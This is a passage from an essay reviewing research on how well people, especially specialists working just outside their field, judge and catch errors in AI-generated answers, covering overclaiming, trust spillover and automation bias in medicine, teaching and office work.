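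People can miss that a question has left their field when its words sound familiar. *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning, 2015) reports a series of experiments on overclaiming, which means claiming to know things that do not exist. In one experiment, 100 people rated their general knowledge of personal finance and then their knowledge of 15 financial terms. Three of the terms, including "pre-rated stocks" and "annualized credit", were made up. The Irish Times' *Your Money* reports that 93% of participants claimed to know at least one of them. The more people thought they knew about finance, the more knowledge of the made-up terms they claimed, regardless of how much they actually knew.

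To test whether people were simply showing off, the researchers warned some participants that a list contained made-up terms. Fradera (2015) recounts in *Experts are especially prone to claiming they know more than they do* that the warning made people more willing to say they had never heard of a term, but those who felt expert still overclaimed more than the rest. The researchers also gave some people an easy quiz about American cities, which made them feel more knowledgeable about geography. These people were then more likely than those who had taken a hard quiz, or none, to say they knew of places that do not exist, such as Cashmere, Oregon.

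The quiz is the most useful evidence here because the researchers assigned it at random and it taught people nothing about Cashmere. Doing well on easy questions was enough to make an invented place feel familiar. A reviewer who has just approved ten routine answers could similarly feel familiar with something in the eleventh that they have never encountered.

Overclaiming was also specific to the subject. People who felt knowledgeable about biology overclaimed in biology. That protects a biologist reviewing a contract, but it may do little for the cardiologist, who may feel like an outsider and be careful if they think of the gout plan as rheumatology, but feel knowledgeable if they think of it as medicine. If so, the third claim would be most likely to hold in neighbouring fields, where people who feel knowledgeable may also find it hard to admit that a question is beyond them. The psychologist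 J. V. Bradley reported in 1981 that experts were unwilling to admit ignorance in their own subject.

### The dispute over the Dunning-Kruger effect

In a well-known 1999 study, Justin Kruger and David Dunning gave people a test of logical reasoning and asked how they had done compared with others. The bottom quarter scored at around the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 68th. Kruger and Dunning argued that judging an answer takes the same knowledge as producing one, so people who lack the knowledge cannot see that they lack it. By that reasoning, reviewers working outside their field would be worse at judging answers and also less aware that they were worse.

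Critics reply that much of the pattern is regression to the mean, a statistical effect that appears whenever luck affects a score. Suppose that everyone taking a test is equally good, would score 60 on average, and expects 65. Luck gives some people 50 and others 70. Those who got 50 seem to have overestimated themselves by 15 points, and those who got 70 to have underestimated themselves by 5. A graph of these results would make the least skilled people look the least self-aware, even though everyone was equally skilled and equally self-aware.

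The pattern can also arise without luck. If everyone makes a vague and slightly flattering guess about their own ability, the guess will be furthest from the truth for those who do worst. However, *Unattractive people are unaware of their (un)attractiveness*, a study of self-assessment in a different area, cites both the later experiments in Kruger and Dunning's original paper and subsequent research as evidence that regression does not explain the whole effect.

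In *Skill and self-knowledge*, McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022) tested the explanation more directly. They gave 151 students and alumni two sets of visual reasoning puzzles, one to measure skill and the other to measure self-assessment, which removes most of the regression to the mean. Participants rated their confidence after each puzzle in the second set. Those who did worse were appropriately less confident. Their confidence was a poorer guide to which of their answers were right, but only because they had less information, which they used as efficiently as the better performers used theirs. The Dunning-Kruger pattern still appeared in the overall self-estimates, but differences in the scores explained nearly all of it.

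These comparisons are between people, whereas a reviewer who moves from cardiology to rheumatology is one person with two levels of skill. If the same pattern holds within a person, the reviewer's confidence should fall in the neighbouring field, and their self-monitoring should work just as well. But they would have less knowledge to draw on, so the cases they felt unsure about would be a poorer guide to the cases they had got wrong. A rule that lets reviewers refer whatever they doubt would then work worst outside their specialty.

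### Confidence in an AI system's answer

People who judge AI output are assessing an answer they didn't produce, usually alongside an explanation that can affect their confidence. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people questions with a language model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. They compared these estimates with the model's confidence, the probability it assigned internally to its answer, which users normally don't see. Some questions were multiple-choice, on subjects from school to professional level, and others were general trivia.

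On the multiple-choice questions, people overestimated how often the models were right. They were also poor at telling which answers to trust. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time. People's confidence was higher for the right one only about 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. So the models' internal confidence contained useful information about their errors that was missing from their explanations.

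Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They did so 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with a bare statement such as "I am not sure the answer is [B]". Plous's *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* describes a similar result without AI. In a 1965 study by Stuart Oskamp, people's confidence rose as they received more information, but their accuracy did not.

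Steyvers and colleagues also varied how sure the explanations sounded. In the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. People's own answers did not improve, because they didn't know enough to replace a wrong answer with a right one. That limitation would matter less for a reviewer who can pass a doubtful case to a specialist.

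For each subject, the study compared participants who expected to get more than half of such questions right with those who expected to do worse. With GPT-3.5, the self-described knowledgeable group distinguished right from wrong answers 60% of the time and the others 58%, a difference that could easily be chance. The two groups' calibration was almost identical, and the knowledgeable group showed no advantage with PaLM 2, the other model tested this way. Few participants had specialist knowledge, however, and their typical estimates of their own accuracy ran from 30% to 45%, depending on the subject. The result is therefore better evidence about people who feel fairly knowledgeable than about experts, and both models are several generations old.

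Knowing about AI does not make up for not knowing the subject, and may even make people worse at judging their own performance. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, had 246 people use ChatGPT to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test, which required no knowledge of law. Participants got about 13 right, three more than a comparison group without AI, but overestimated their score by about four points. Those with more technical knowledge of AI were more confident and judged their own performance less accurately. A second study with 452 people found the same pattern even though, as Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* explains, participants could earn extra money for judging themselves accurately. Most participants in that study rarely prompted ChatGPT more than once per question.

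The link with AI literacy is a correlation, so people who know more about AI may differ in other ways too. The Dunning-Kruger pattern also disappeared among those using ChatGPT, possibly because people with the same assistant get more similar scores, and the pattern is less likely to show up when the gap between strong and weak performers is smaller.

People can also underestimate themselves. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their score on a six-question final test, and on average they predicted too low. The group without AI underestimated by 0.93 points and the four groups with AI by between 0.53 and 0.68, a difference that could be due to chance. These results could differ from those of Fernandes's participants because predicting a test score is a different task from judging answers produced with ChatGPT, or because people underestimate themselves on tests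 they find easy, as Moore and Healy's work suggests.

Some users say they adjust their trust to the subject. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reports a survey of 192 people, one of whom would never trust ChatGPT with important and complex questions, "especially in areas where I have no knowledge myself", but relied on it for everyday ones. A careful reviewer from a neighbouring field ought to think this way, but people's accounts of their own judgement are not always reliable. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes an experiment in which estate agents and students valued houses after seeing asking prices that the researchers had manipulated. The prices swayed the agents as much as the students. The students admitted this, while the agents largely denied it and credited their professional judgement.

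None of these studies of AI output asked specialists to rate their confidence both inside and outside their field. As of May 2026, Requarth knew of no study that had followed scientists using AI in their own field to see whether it shifted their thinking without their noticing. The best evidence so far on how confidence changes when people leave their field is McKenzie's experiment with students and IT professionals, which did not involve AI.

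## Does catching an AI's errors in one field make people warier in another?

A cardiologist who sees nothing wrong with the gout plan might still have reason to doubt it, because the same AI system has just made a mistake about a heart valve. Crichton's newspaper reader ignores this kind of warning. Whether the reader is wrong to ignore it depends on how closely a source's errors in one field are related to its errors in another. In experiments, people often make the opposite mistake and let one failure lower their trust in things that had nothing to do with it.

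### What a reviewer should infer

Suppose an AI system is either careful, with 5% of its answers wrong in every field, or careless, with 30% wrong in every field. The reviewer thinks the two are equally likely, and so expects 17.5% of answers to be wrong. The reviewer then checks ten answers in their own field and finds three errors. A careful system would make exactly three errors in ten about 1% of the time, and a careless one about 27% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the system is careless is now

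0.2668 / (0.2668 + 0.0105) ≈ 96%

and the expected error rate in any other field is 0.96 × 30% + 0.04 × 5%, or about 29%. The same calculation for other results gives:

| Errors in ten answers | Probability that the system is careless | Expected error rate in another field |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 6% |
| 1 | 28% | 12% |
| 2 | 76% | 24% |
| 3 | 96% | 29% |

A reviewer who finds one error in ten answers should be less worried about other fields than before, because that result is more typical of the careful system. Losing faith in the system because of that error would be an overreaction.

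All of this assumes that the system is equally reliable in every field. If its reliability in one field is independent of its reliability in another, the reviewer should still expect 17.5% of answers in other fields to be wrong, whether they have seen three errors or ten correct answers in their own. If there is a 50% chance that the second field shares the reliability of the first, and the two are otherwise independent, three errors should raise the expected error rate in the second field to about 23%. So forgetting the errors is a mistake only to the extent that errors in the two fields are correlated.

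The forum post *Gell-Mann checks* states the same condition. Its author had agreed with most of what a philosophy teacher said until the teacher got nuclear power wrong, and then wondered whether to doubt the philosophy too. But a philosophy teacher doesn't claim to understand reactors, whereas a newspaper claims to cover every subject with equal rigour, so its errors about nuclear power give more reason to doubt its politics coverage. The post also argues that people who fail to notice their own confusion about one subject may do the same with others. By that reasoning, the kind of error matters. An AI system that invents a reference in a cardiology answer could plausibly do so in any field, but if it omits a fact about heart valves, the reviewer may learn little about its reliability on gout.

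Even justified suspicion makes a reviewer more willing to flag answers, but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones (sensitivity, or d'). Suspicion is more useful if it leads them to look something up or consult a rheumatologist.

### One answer or a whole task

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured the "human generalisation function", their term for how people extrapolate from an answer they have seen to other questions. They asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered another question, and let them revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 sets of test problems, on subjects from mathematics to law.

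For most pairs of questions picked at random, people did not change their estimate. They had seen the first answer only moments earlier, so they presumably thought it irrelevant or didn't bother to revise. The researchers then focused on pairs that seemed likely to change people's minds, collected 18,972 responses in all, and trained a small language model to predict when people would revise. The model predicted that an error in chemistry would probably change people's estimates for a question about metabolism, but that a correct answer about a television sitcom would not change their estimates for basic arithmetic.

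Wrong answers had more effect than right ones. Across random pairs, the predicted chance of a revision averaged 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. That difference needn't be a bias, because when errors are rare, each one is more informative than a correct answer. In the two-state example, a single wrong answer should raise the expected error rate from 17.5% to about 26%, while a single right answer should lower it only to about 16%.

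People seem to carry more over when they have used a system for a whole task. In the controlled simulations reported in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), rating the AI 10 points higher after one task raised the initial rating for the next by about 3 to 4 points, even when the two tasks were unrelated. Carrying nothing over would give zero, and treating the AI as equally reliable at everything would give about 10. For unrelated tasks, even 3 points may be too many.

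*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) similarly reports that people expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence against this, and were slow to learn the AI's strengths and weaknesses. A reviewer who thinks this way would be warier of the gout plan after seeing the valve error, but would trust the plan just as readily after seeing good answers about valves.

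### One failure that spreads

Research on older kinds of automation offers more examples of one failure making people trust everything else less. In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice (2009) had 36 people watch two gauges while doing a tracking task that simulated a drone flight. Each gauge had an automated aid, and the two aids differed in reliability. Participants seemed to combine their experience of both aids into one estimate for the whole system instead of judging each separately, a habit researchers call system-wide trust.

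*What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) describes later experiments that found the same spillover with four gauges and with eight. Some spillover might seem reasonable with only two gauges, because the bad aid was half of the system. The researchers also asked 94 people to imagine a flight. Those who read that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake also reported less trust in the autopilot, the wing flaps, the landing gear and the video screens. In a second study, a faulty fuel light in an imaginary rental car lowered trust in the brakes and the power steering. Passengers know little about how an aircraft's systems are connected, so a little extra worry about the landing gear may be sensible, but oxygen masks have no obvious connection to video screens.

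Distrust can also spread from one AI system to another. In *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023), people read a news story in which either an algorithm or a person in Arkansas had wrongly cut a disabled woman's hours of care. They then rated how likely another algorithm or person in Kentucky was to miscalculate. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating was 5.3 for the algorithm and 4.8 for the person. The pattern was the same among people who worked or had trained in technology.

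They attribute it to a belief that algorithms are all much alike. When they told people that different states used very different algorithms, the gap between algorithms and people nearly disappeared. It also disappeared when they said a person would make the final decision with the algorithm's help. They did not say whether that person could spot the algorithm's mistakes, so having a reviewer may reassure people more than it should.

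In these studies, which are often cited as evidence of overgeneralised distrust, the second algorithm always did much the same job as the first. They therefore show that people generalise between systems, whereas the cardiologist has to decide whether to generalise between subjects. People in the Arkansas study expected more errors from the second algorithm than from the second person, but they had all read about a failure, so the result doesn't show how much the story had changed their expectations.

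*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) examined how people react to a model's errors within a single task. In one of its five studies, people predicted how well business students had done, using information from their applications. Some first saw a statistical model's forecasts for the same task and how far off they were. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own. Those who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, although it was more accurate than they were. In another study, where people ranked American states by air traffic, their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's, but seeing it perform still made them less likely to choose it. Seeing human forecasts did not reliably reduce confidence in the human forecaster.

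So people remember a machine's errors, at least for a few minutes and within the same task, and may even give them too much weight.

### Good impressions spread too

In *Epistemic spillovers*, Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019) tested whether people would trust someone's judgement of shapes because they agreed with that person about politics. Participants had to say whether coloured shapes were "blaps", a made-up category. They saw how four computer programs, presented as other participants, answered the same questions and political ones, and learned after each shape who had been right. Two programs agreed with the participant on 80% of the political questions and two on 20%. In each pair, one was right about 80% of the shapes and the other about 50%, no better than guessing.

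When participants later chose whose answers to see, and no preference would have meant choosing each source 25% of the time, they chose as follows:

| Source | Share of choices | Rated competence with shapes (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Similar politics, accurate | 33% | 75 |
| Similar politics, guessing | 30% | 69 |
| Different politics, accurate | 24% | 63 |
| Different politics, guessing | 13% | 56 |

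People preferred a like-minded source that was guessing to an accurate one with different politics, even though they had seen the results of its earlier answers. The study may overstate how common this is, because only the 97 of 154 participants who had correctly learned which sources were similar to them made these choices. Participants also thought the sources were people. Still, if an unrelated impression can outweigh a visible track record, it could easily sway a reviewer in a neighbouring field who has no track record to check.

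The result closest to Crichton's anecdote comes from a simulated smart home. In *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022), 82 students set the lights in four rooms, by hand or through a voice assistant. The automation worked perfectly at first, then began to fail 40% of the time in the living room. Some students had one assistant for the whole house, and others had a different assistant, with its own voice, in each room.

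All the students lost trust in the living room's lights. Their trust in the other rooms barely changed if they had four assistants, but rose from around 46 out of 100 to between 63 and 68 if they had one, apparently because the failures in one room made the others look better by comparison. The other rooms were perfectly reliable for both groups, yet only the students with one assistant came to trust them more. This counts against another explanation the researchers considered, that these students were simply learning how reliable the other rooms were. The number of assistants affected the trust students reported, but not how often they used the automation.

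A reviewer could react the same way and conclude from the valve error that the AI system is bad at valves but fine at everything else. That reviewer would remember the error and still become less careful with the gout plan.

### Why the results point in different directions

The answer may depend partly on whether people think they are dealing with one system or several. Voices separated the rooms in the smart home, and a description of different algorithms was enough to stop distrust from spreading between states. A general-purpose chatbot answers questions about valves, gout and tax law under one name and in one style, which should encourage users to form a single impression of it. But that impression can be good or bad, and the single assistant in the smart home gained trust in three rooms while losing it in the fourth.

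People's judgments of an AI also depend on how easy the task looks. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) quotes the abstract of a study in which people read too much into an AI's failures on tasks humans find easy and its successes on tasks humans find hard. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which people judged a system less accurate after an error on an "easy" task than after one on a "hard" task.

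This could affect specialists in two ways. A cardiologist who sees the system make what looks like an elementary mistake about blood thinners might conclude that it is bad at medicine in general. But the same cardiologist may be too impressed by a competent-looking answer about a disease they find difficult. The two reactions could cancel out, or the more recent one could outweigh the other. None of these experiments compared specialists with other people in this way.

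How people learn about the error also matters. In most of these experiments, the researchers made the failure obvious and asked about trust soon afterwards. Crichton's reader had to notice the mistakes alone, and nobody then asked how far to believe the foreign news. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, distinguish between being sceptical of an answer, checking it and relying on it. People can doubt an answer and use it anyway, particularly when they are trying to finish a task. An experiment that asks about trust may therefore find wariness in people who would still have approved the next plan without checking it.

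### How uneven are an AI's errors?

If an AI's reliability varies a lot between fields, people who form one overall impression of it will sometimes trust it where it is weak. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models. Both can do all arithmetic. The second can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user gives the first model only arithmetic, and it gets 100% right. The user might reasonably infer that the second can do all mathematics, and give it all three kinds of question. With equal numbers of each, it gets 67% right. The second model can do more but is less accurate in use, because its pattern of abilities misleads the user.

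The researchers found real examples in Llama-2, a language model released in 2023. It calculated an economic quantity correctly but then failed at basic arithmetic, and it tracked players swapping positions in one football problem but not in another with almost the same wording. People who had seen the first answer in each pair became more confident that the model would get the second question right.

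The researchers also estimated how well people's predictions would match the performance of eight models. If people used a model whenever they thought it more likely to be right than wrong, GPT-4 ranked best. If they used it only when they were at least 99% sure, GPT-4 ranked worst, which suggests that stronger models can inspire false confidence. But the eight scores in that case ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, and the beliefs were a trained model's predictions of what people would think. All eight models are also several generations old, so these results can't establish how evenly current models' errors are spread.

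An AI's errors in one field can be evidence about its reliability in another, even if it is more reliable in one than the other. Suppose a strong model gets 5% of cardiology answers and 20% of rheumatology answers wrong, and a weak one gets 15% and 45% wrong. If a reviewer doesn't know which model they are using, several errors in cardiology would suggest it is the weak one, so they should expect more errors in rheumatology too. This inference fails only if models that do better in cardiology are no more likely to do better in rheumatology.

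Errors may also depend more on the type of content than on the field. Blanchard and colleagues list numerical claims, policy provisions and citations among the types of content that might be especially error-prone, all of which can appear in almost any subject. A cardiologist who has caught a wrong dose might do better to check the doses in the gout plan than to distrust every part of it equally.

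In one study that Blanchard and colleagues review, descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail helped people catch its errors in three domains. General warnings that the system could make mistakes had weak and mixed effects. But none of the studies they review compared how carefully the same people checked different kinds of content, so it is still unclear whether users check an AI's answers more carefully in some subjects than in others.

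## How well do professionals catch wrong advice at the edge of their field?

Experiments that give professionals wrong advice and count how often they reject it are more informative than questions about trust. One such experiment included reviewers from different medical specialties.

### Radiologists and their neighbours

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, recruited 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine from hospitals in the United States and Canada. The internal and emergency doctors were adjacent reviewers because they often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them.

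Each doctor judged eight cases. Each case included a chest X-ray that the doctor could enlarge and adjust, a short patient history, and advice that gave some findings and a main diagnosis. The advice was wrong in two cases, picked at random for each doctor, and correct in the other six. The wrong advice included plausible findings to support the wrong diagnosis. The researchers told some doctors that the advice came from an AI model called CHEST-AI, and others that it came from an experienced radiologist called Dr. S. Johnson. They said that both performed as well as experts.

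Human experts had written all of the advice, so the experiment shows how doctors treat advice they believe comes from an AI. Radiologists had judged the errors plausible, whereas a real AI might make stranger mistakes, which could be easier or harder to notice.

The doctors rated the advice on a scale from 1 to 7, then accepted the diagnosis, with or without a slight change, or rejected it and gave their own. Wrong advice lowered the ratings by 1.00 points among radiologists and by 0.40 among the other doctors. Among radiologists, 28% rejected both pieces of wrong advice, compared with 17% of the other doctors, and 28% accepted both, compared with 42%.

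These results fit domain-bounded vigilance. But when the advice was wrong instead of right, the accuracy of the final diagnoses fell by about 40 percentage points among radiologists and 38 among the others, so by that measure the radiologists' extra training did not protect them.

### Why accuracy fell by the same amount

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the wrong advice doctors rejected. Each doctor saw two pieces of wrong advice, so those who neither rejected both nor accepted both must have rejected one. Among the radiologists, 28% rejected both and 44% rejected one, so overall they rejected 50% of the wrong advice (28% plus half of 44%). The same calculation gives 38% for the other doctors.

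The researchers counted a diagnosis as right if the doctor had rejected wrong advice or accepted correct advice. The hit rate is therefore the accuracy with wrong advice, and the false-alarm rate is 100% minus the accuracy with correct advice. Radiologists' accuracy was 50% with wrong advice and 40 points higher, or about 90%, with correct advice, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 10%. For the other doctors, the false-alarm rate works out to about 25%.

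| | Radiologists | Internal and emergency doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice rejected (hit rate) | 50% | 38% |
| Correct advice rejected (false-alarm rate) | 10% | 25% |
| Gap in accuracy between correct and wrong advice | 40 points | 38 points |
| Sensitivity (d') | 1.3 | 0.4 |

The doctors outside radiology did worse than the radiologists with both correct and wrong advice, so the gap between their accuracy on the two was no wider. This gap is a poor measure of skill. Someone who rejected 30% of the advice at random, without looking at the X-rays, would be right 70% of the time when the advice was correct and 30% of the time when it was wrong, which is also a gap of 40 points.

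Sensitivity is the better measure, and it was much lower outside radiology. If both groups had rejected 10% of the correct advice, the bell-curve model implies that radiologists would have caught about half of the errors and the other doctors about 18%. These are rough estimates from group averages, with only two wrong cases per doctor, but the difference is large. It also fits the interpretation in *Investigating physician trust in AI systems* that over-reliance was more pronounced among the doctors with less expertise in the task.

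Specialty may not explain all of that difference. The radiologists had practised for seven years on average, compared with about four in internal medicine and six in emergency medicine. Nobody tested the radiologists on a task from internal medicine, so they may also have been more careful people in general, or have taken an online study about X-rays more seriously.

Doctors in both groups were more confident in their right diagnoses than in their wrong ones, so asking for a second opinion when they felt unsure would have caught some of the errors. This is only weak evidence against the second claim, that confidence fails to fall with accuracy, because the doctors rated their confidence on a seven-point scale, which can't be compared directly with the percentage they got right.

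Wrong advice was especially damaging in two cases where the disease lay behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, places where doctors are known to miss disease. To reject the advice, a doctor had to know to look there, as with the azathioprine in the gout plan.

Radiologists rated the same advice about half a point lower when they thought it came from an AI, but they followed it just as often. If a hospital surveyed its radiologists about the tool, they would express more scepticism than they showed in their diagnoses.

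### Showing doctors where to look

Explanations might help reviewers from an adjacent field. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) ran a similar experiment with 222 doctors, but marked some of the X-rays to show where the suggested condition was visible. The marks raised accuracy by 5.7% among doctors in internal and emergency medicine, enough to bring them level with the radiologists. The radiologists' accuracy rose by 3.4%, which could be due to chance.

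But all the advice in this experiment was correct. A doctor who accepted every diagnosis without opening an X-ray would have had a perfect score, so the marks may have helped doctors see the disease or just made them more willing to agree. The experiment would have needed to include wrong advice to tell which. The gains of 5.7% and 3.4% are also too close to show that the marks helped one group more than the other.

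Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024) describes an experiment with 220 doctors, 132 of them radiologists, which suggested that doctors may rely too much on an AI that points to a specific area of an X-ray. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found 13 studies that measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance with an AI. Performance improved in five, stayed the same in six and got worse in two.

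### Doing a neighbour's job with AI

A study of office workers gives the clearest comparison between people close to a field and people far from it. *The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025) studied employees of IG, a British financial technology company, who tried to do the work of the people who write articles for its website. *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts* (Rand, 2026) reports that the 78 participants were 12 of the regular writers, 26 marketing specialists, and 40 technologists such as software developers and data scientists. The marketing specialists worked in a field close to article writing, while the technologists' work was distant from it.

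Everyone first outlined an article and then wrote it. The researchers randomly gave some participants the company's own AI tools. These are the average grades out of five, mostly from Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won't Make Your Employees Experts* (2026):

| | Regular writers | Marketing specialists | Technologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outline without AI | 3.82 | 3.04 | 3.02 |
| Outline with AI | 4.12 | 4.18 | 4.05 |
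| Finished article with AI | 3.96 | 3.92 | about 3.4 |

With AI, the marketing specialists wrote articles about as good as the regular writers'. The technologists' articles scored about 3.4 whether or not they had AI. Everyone wrote faster with AI, taking 22 minutes on average instead of 87.

Some of the technologists' changes made the AI's text worse. Candelon and Bojinov (2026), in *Hitting the 'GenAI wall'*, report that the technologists cut phrases they regarded as marketing spin, removed calls to action, and shortened articles so much that the articles were less likely to rank well in search engines. One data scientist admitted not understanding what the AI was doing and said, "I added random stuff to make it more 'marketing.'" Others just pasted in what the AI had written.

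If a reviewer cut good text, that would count as a false alarm. The technologists applied the standards of technical documents, which are supposed to be short and direct, so they saw faults where a marketer would have seen none. Someone reviewing an AI's work far from their own field could do the same.

The marketing specialists' results are evidence against a sharp drop at the first boundary. They had never written such articles, but they knew what a good one looked like, and that seems to have been enough when they had a draft to work from. When they wrote outlines without AI, they did no better than the technologists, so the whole drop in that task came at the first boundary. The comparison is loose because outlining and writing are different tasks, but it fits the idea that people can often judge work in a neighbouring field that they could not have produced themselves.

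This experiment is limited evidence about error detection because it measured the quality of finished articles, and nobody planted mistakes in the drafts. A marketing article can get a good grade despite a few dull passages, but one missed drug interaction can make an otherwise excellent treatment plan dangerous. The marketers also worked in the same department as the writers, which is closer than many neighbouring specialties. And with only 12 regular writers, divided between those with AI and those without, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between them and the marketers.

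### Specialists miss errors too

If people miss many errors in their own specialty, the fact that they catch few errors outside it is weak evidence for domain-bounded vigilance. In several experiments, the share of errors that specialists caught in their own field, which is the baseline for comparison, was not very high.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build up trust. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

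| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, the three groups performed almost equally well. A hospital that tested its radiologists only with correct suggestions would conclude that experience made no difference. Experience did help when the suggestions were wrong, but they still misled even the most experienced radiologists more than half the time. The radiologists were all working in their own field, so automation bias can do serious damage even when people judge advice within their expertise.

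The raters of educational videos in the experiment by Dong and colleagues did about as well as the radiologists who read chest X-rays. They caught 44% of the 26 planted errors, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. An error counted as caught if the rater rated their agreement with the AI's score at one or two out of five. The raters caught 29% of errors that were two points from the AI's original score and 55% of those four points away. They were somewhat better at catching undeserved praise (51%) than undeserved criticism (40%).

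The raters seldom changed their own scores, revising 17% of their ratings where the AI was right and 21% where the researchers had planted an error. When the AI was wrong, keeping their own scores was often sensible. They had scored every video before they saw the AI's advice, so overlooking an error did not commit them to it. The doctors in Gaube and colleagues' 2021 experiment saw the advice together with the X-ray, so overlooking an error meant a wrong diagnosis. The raters' caution also led them to ignore most of the AI's good advice.

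One error in the study came from a video and was not planted by the researchers. The narrator of a biology lesson said that DNA is copied during the first stage of meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, when the cell actually copies it beforehand. The AI judge caught the error, but all 12 raters accepted the explanation as essentially correct, including one who remarked that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The raters had teaching experience, which does not imply expertise in biology. This is a single example, but it is the kind of error that the researchers kept out of the planted set.

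### Teachers with the answers in front of them

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,339 Greek schoolteachers. Each teacher saw a student's exercise in their own subject, already graded 5 out of 10, and a list of which of the five answers were correct, so lack of knowledge can't explain the results. For some teachers, four answers were correct, so the fair grade was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. For others, only one was correct, so the fair grade was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. The researchers told a random half of the teachers that a colleague had given the grade, and the rest that an AI had.

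Teachers then gave their own grade. When the original grade was too harsh, their grades were on average 1.39 points from the fair grade if they thought a colleague had given the original, and 1.59 points if they thought an AI had. The difference is 0.20 points, or about 14% of the 1.39-point gap. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the teachers, it was 0.30 points, or 22%. When the original grade was too lenient, teachers' grades showed no clear difference between the two cases.

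The 1.39 may matter more than the 22%, which has attracted most of the attention. The teachers knew the subject and had a list of the right and wrong answers. Given a grade that was three points too low, they still ended up nearly a point and a half from the fair grade on average, even when no AI was involved. With a lenient grade, they ended up almost two points away. Some of this may come from reluctance to fail a student or overrule a colleague, and some teachers may not have thought that four right answers out of five deserved an 8. Whatever the reason, most of the remaining error had nothing to do with the AI label.

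In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou explains why a strict AI gets more deference than a strict colleague: "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the quote suggests. The researchers asked about the grader's ability only after the teachers had given their grades. Teachers also rated the AI as less able than the colleague even when both were harsh, although the gap was smaller than when both were lenient.

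The AI label had its clearest effect on teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities, or felt confident with technology. Goulas and colleagues advise caution about these group differences, which are uncertain. Still, the results give no reason to expect that people who are confident with technology are better reviewers.

The teachers only partly corrected a visible error in their own subject, so reviewers in a neighbouring field will probably leave some errors uncorrected for reasons unrelated to their knowledge.

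### When the advice comes from a real model

In the experiments so far, people either wrote the wrong advice themselves or created it by altering an AI's output. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* comes closer to everyday chatbot use. In this trial, held in the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o along with their usual sources, but did not have to. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically.

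Half the physicians received the model's recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers deliberately added errors to three of the six. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants consulted the model. Physicians given sound recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed ones. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second group.

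These averages understate the harm, because half of the cases in the second group contained no errors. If both groups did equally well on those cases, the errors would have cut correct first choices from about 90% to about 62% in the other half. Some of those correct diagnoses may have come from physicians who never looked at the recommendation.

The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice left physicians worse off than no advice. It also didn't sort physicians by specialty, so it provides no direct evidence about reviewers at the edge of their field. The results suggest that 20 hours of training is not enough to protect doctors from a model's errors, but the trial would have needed a group of untrained doctors to show whether the training helped.

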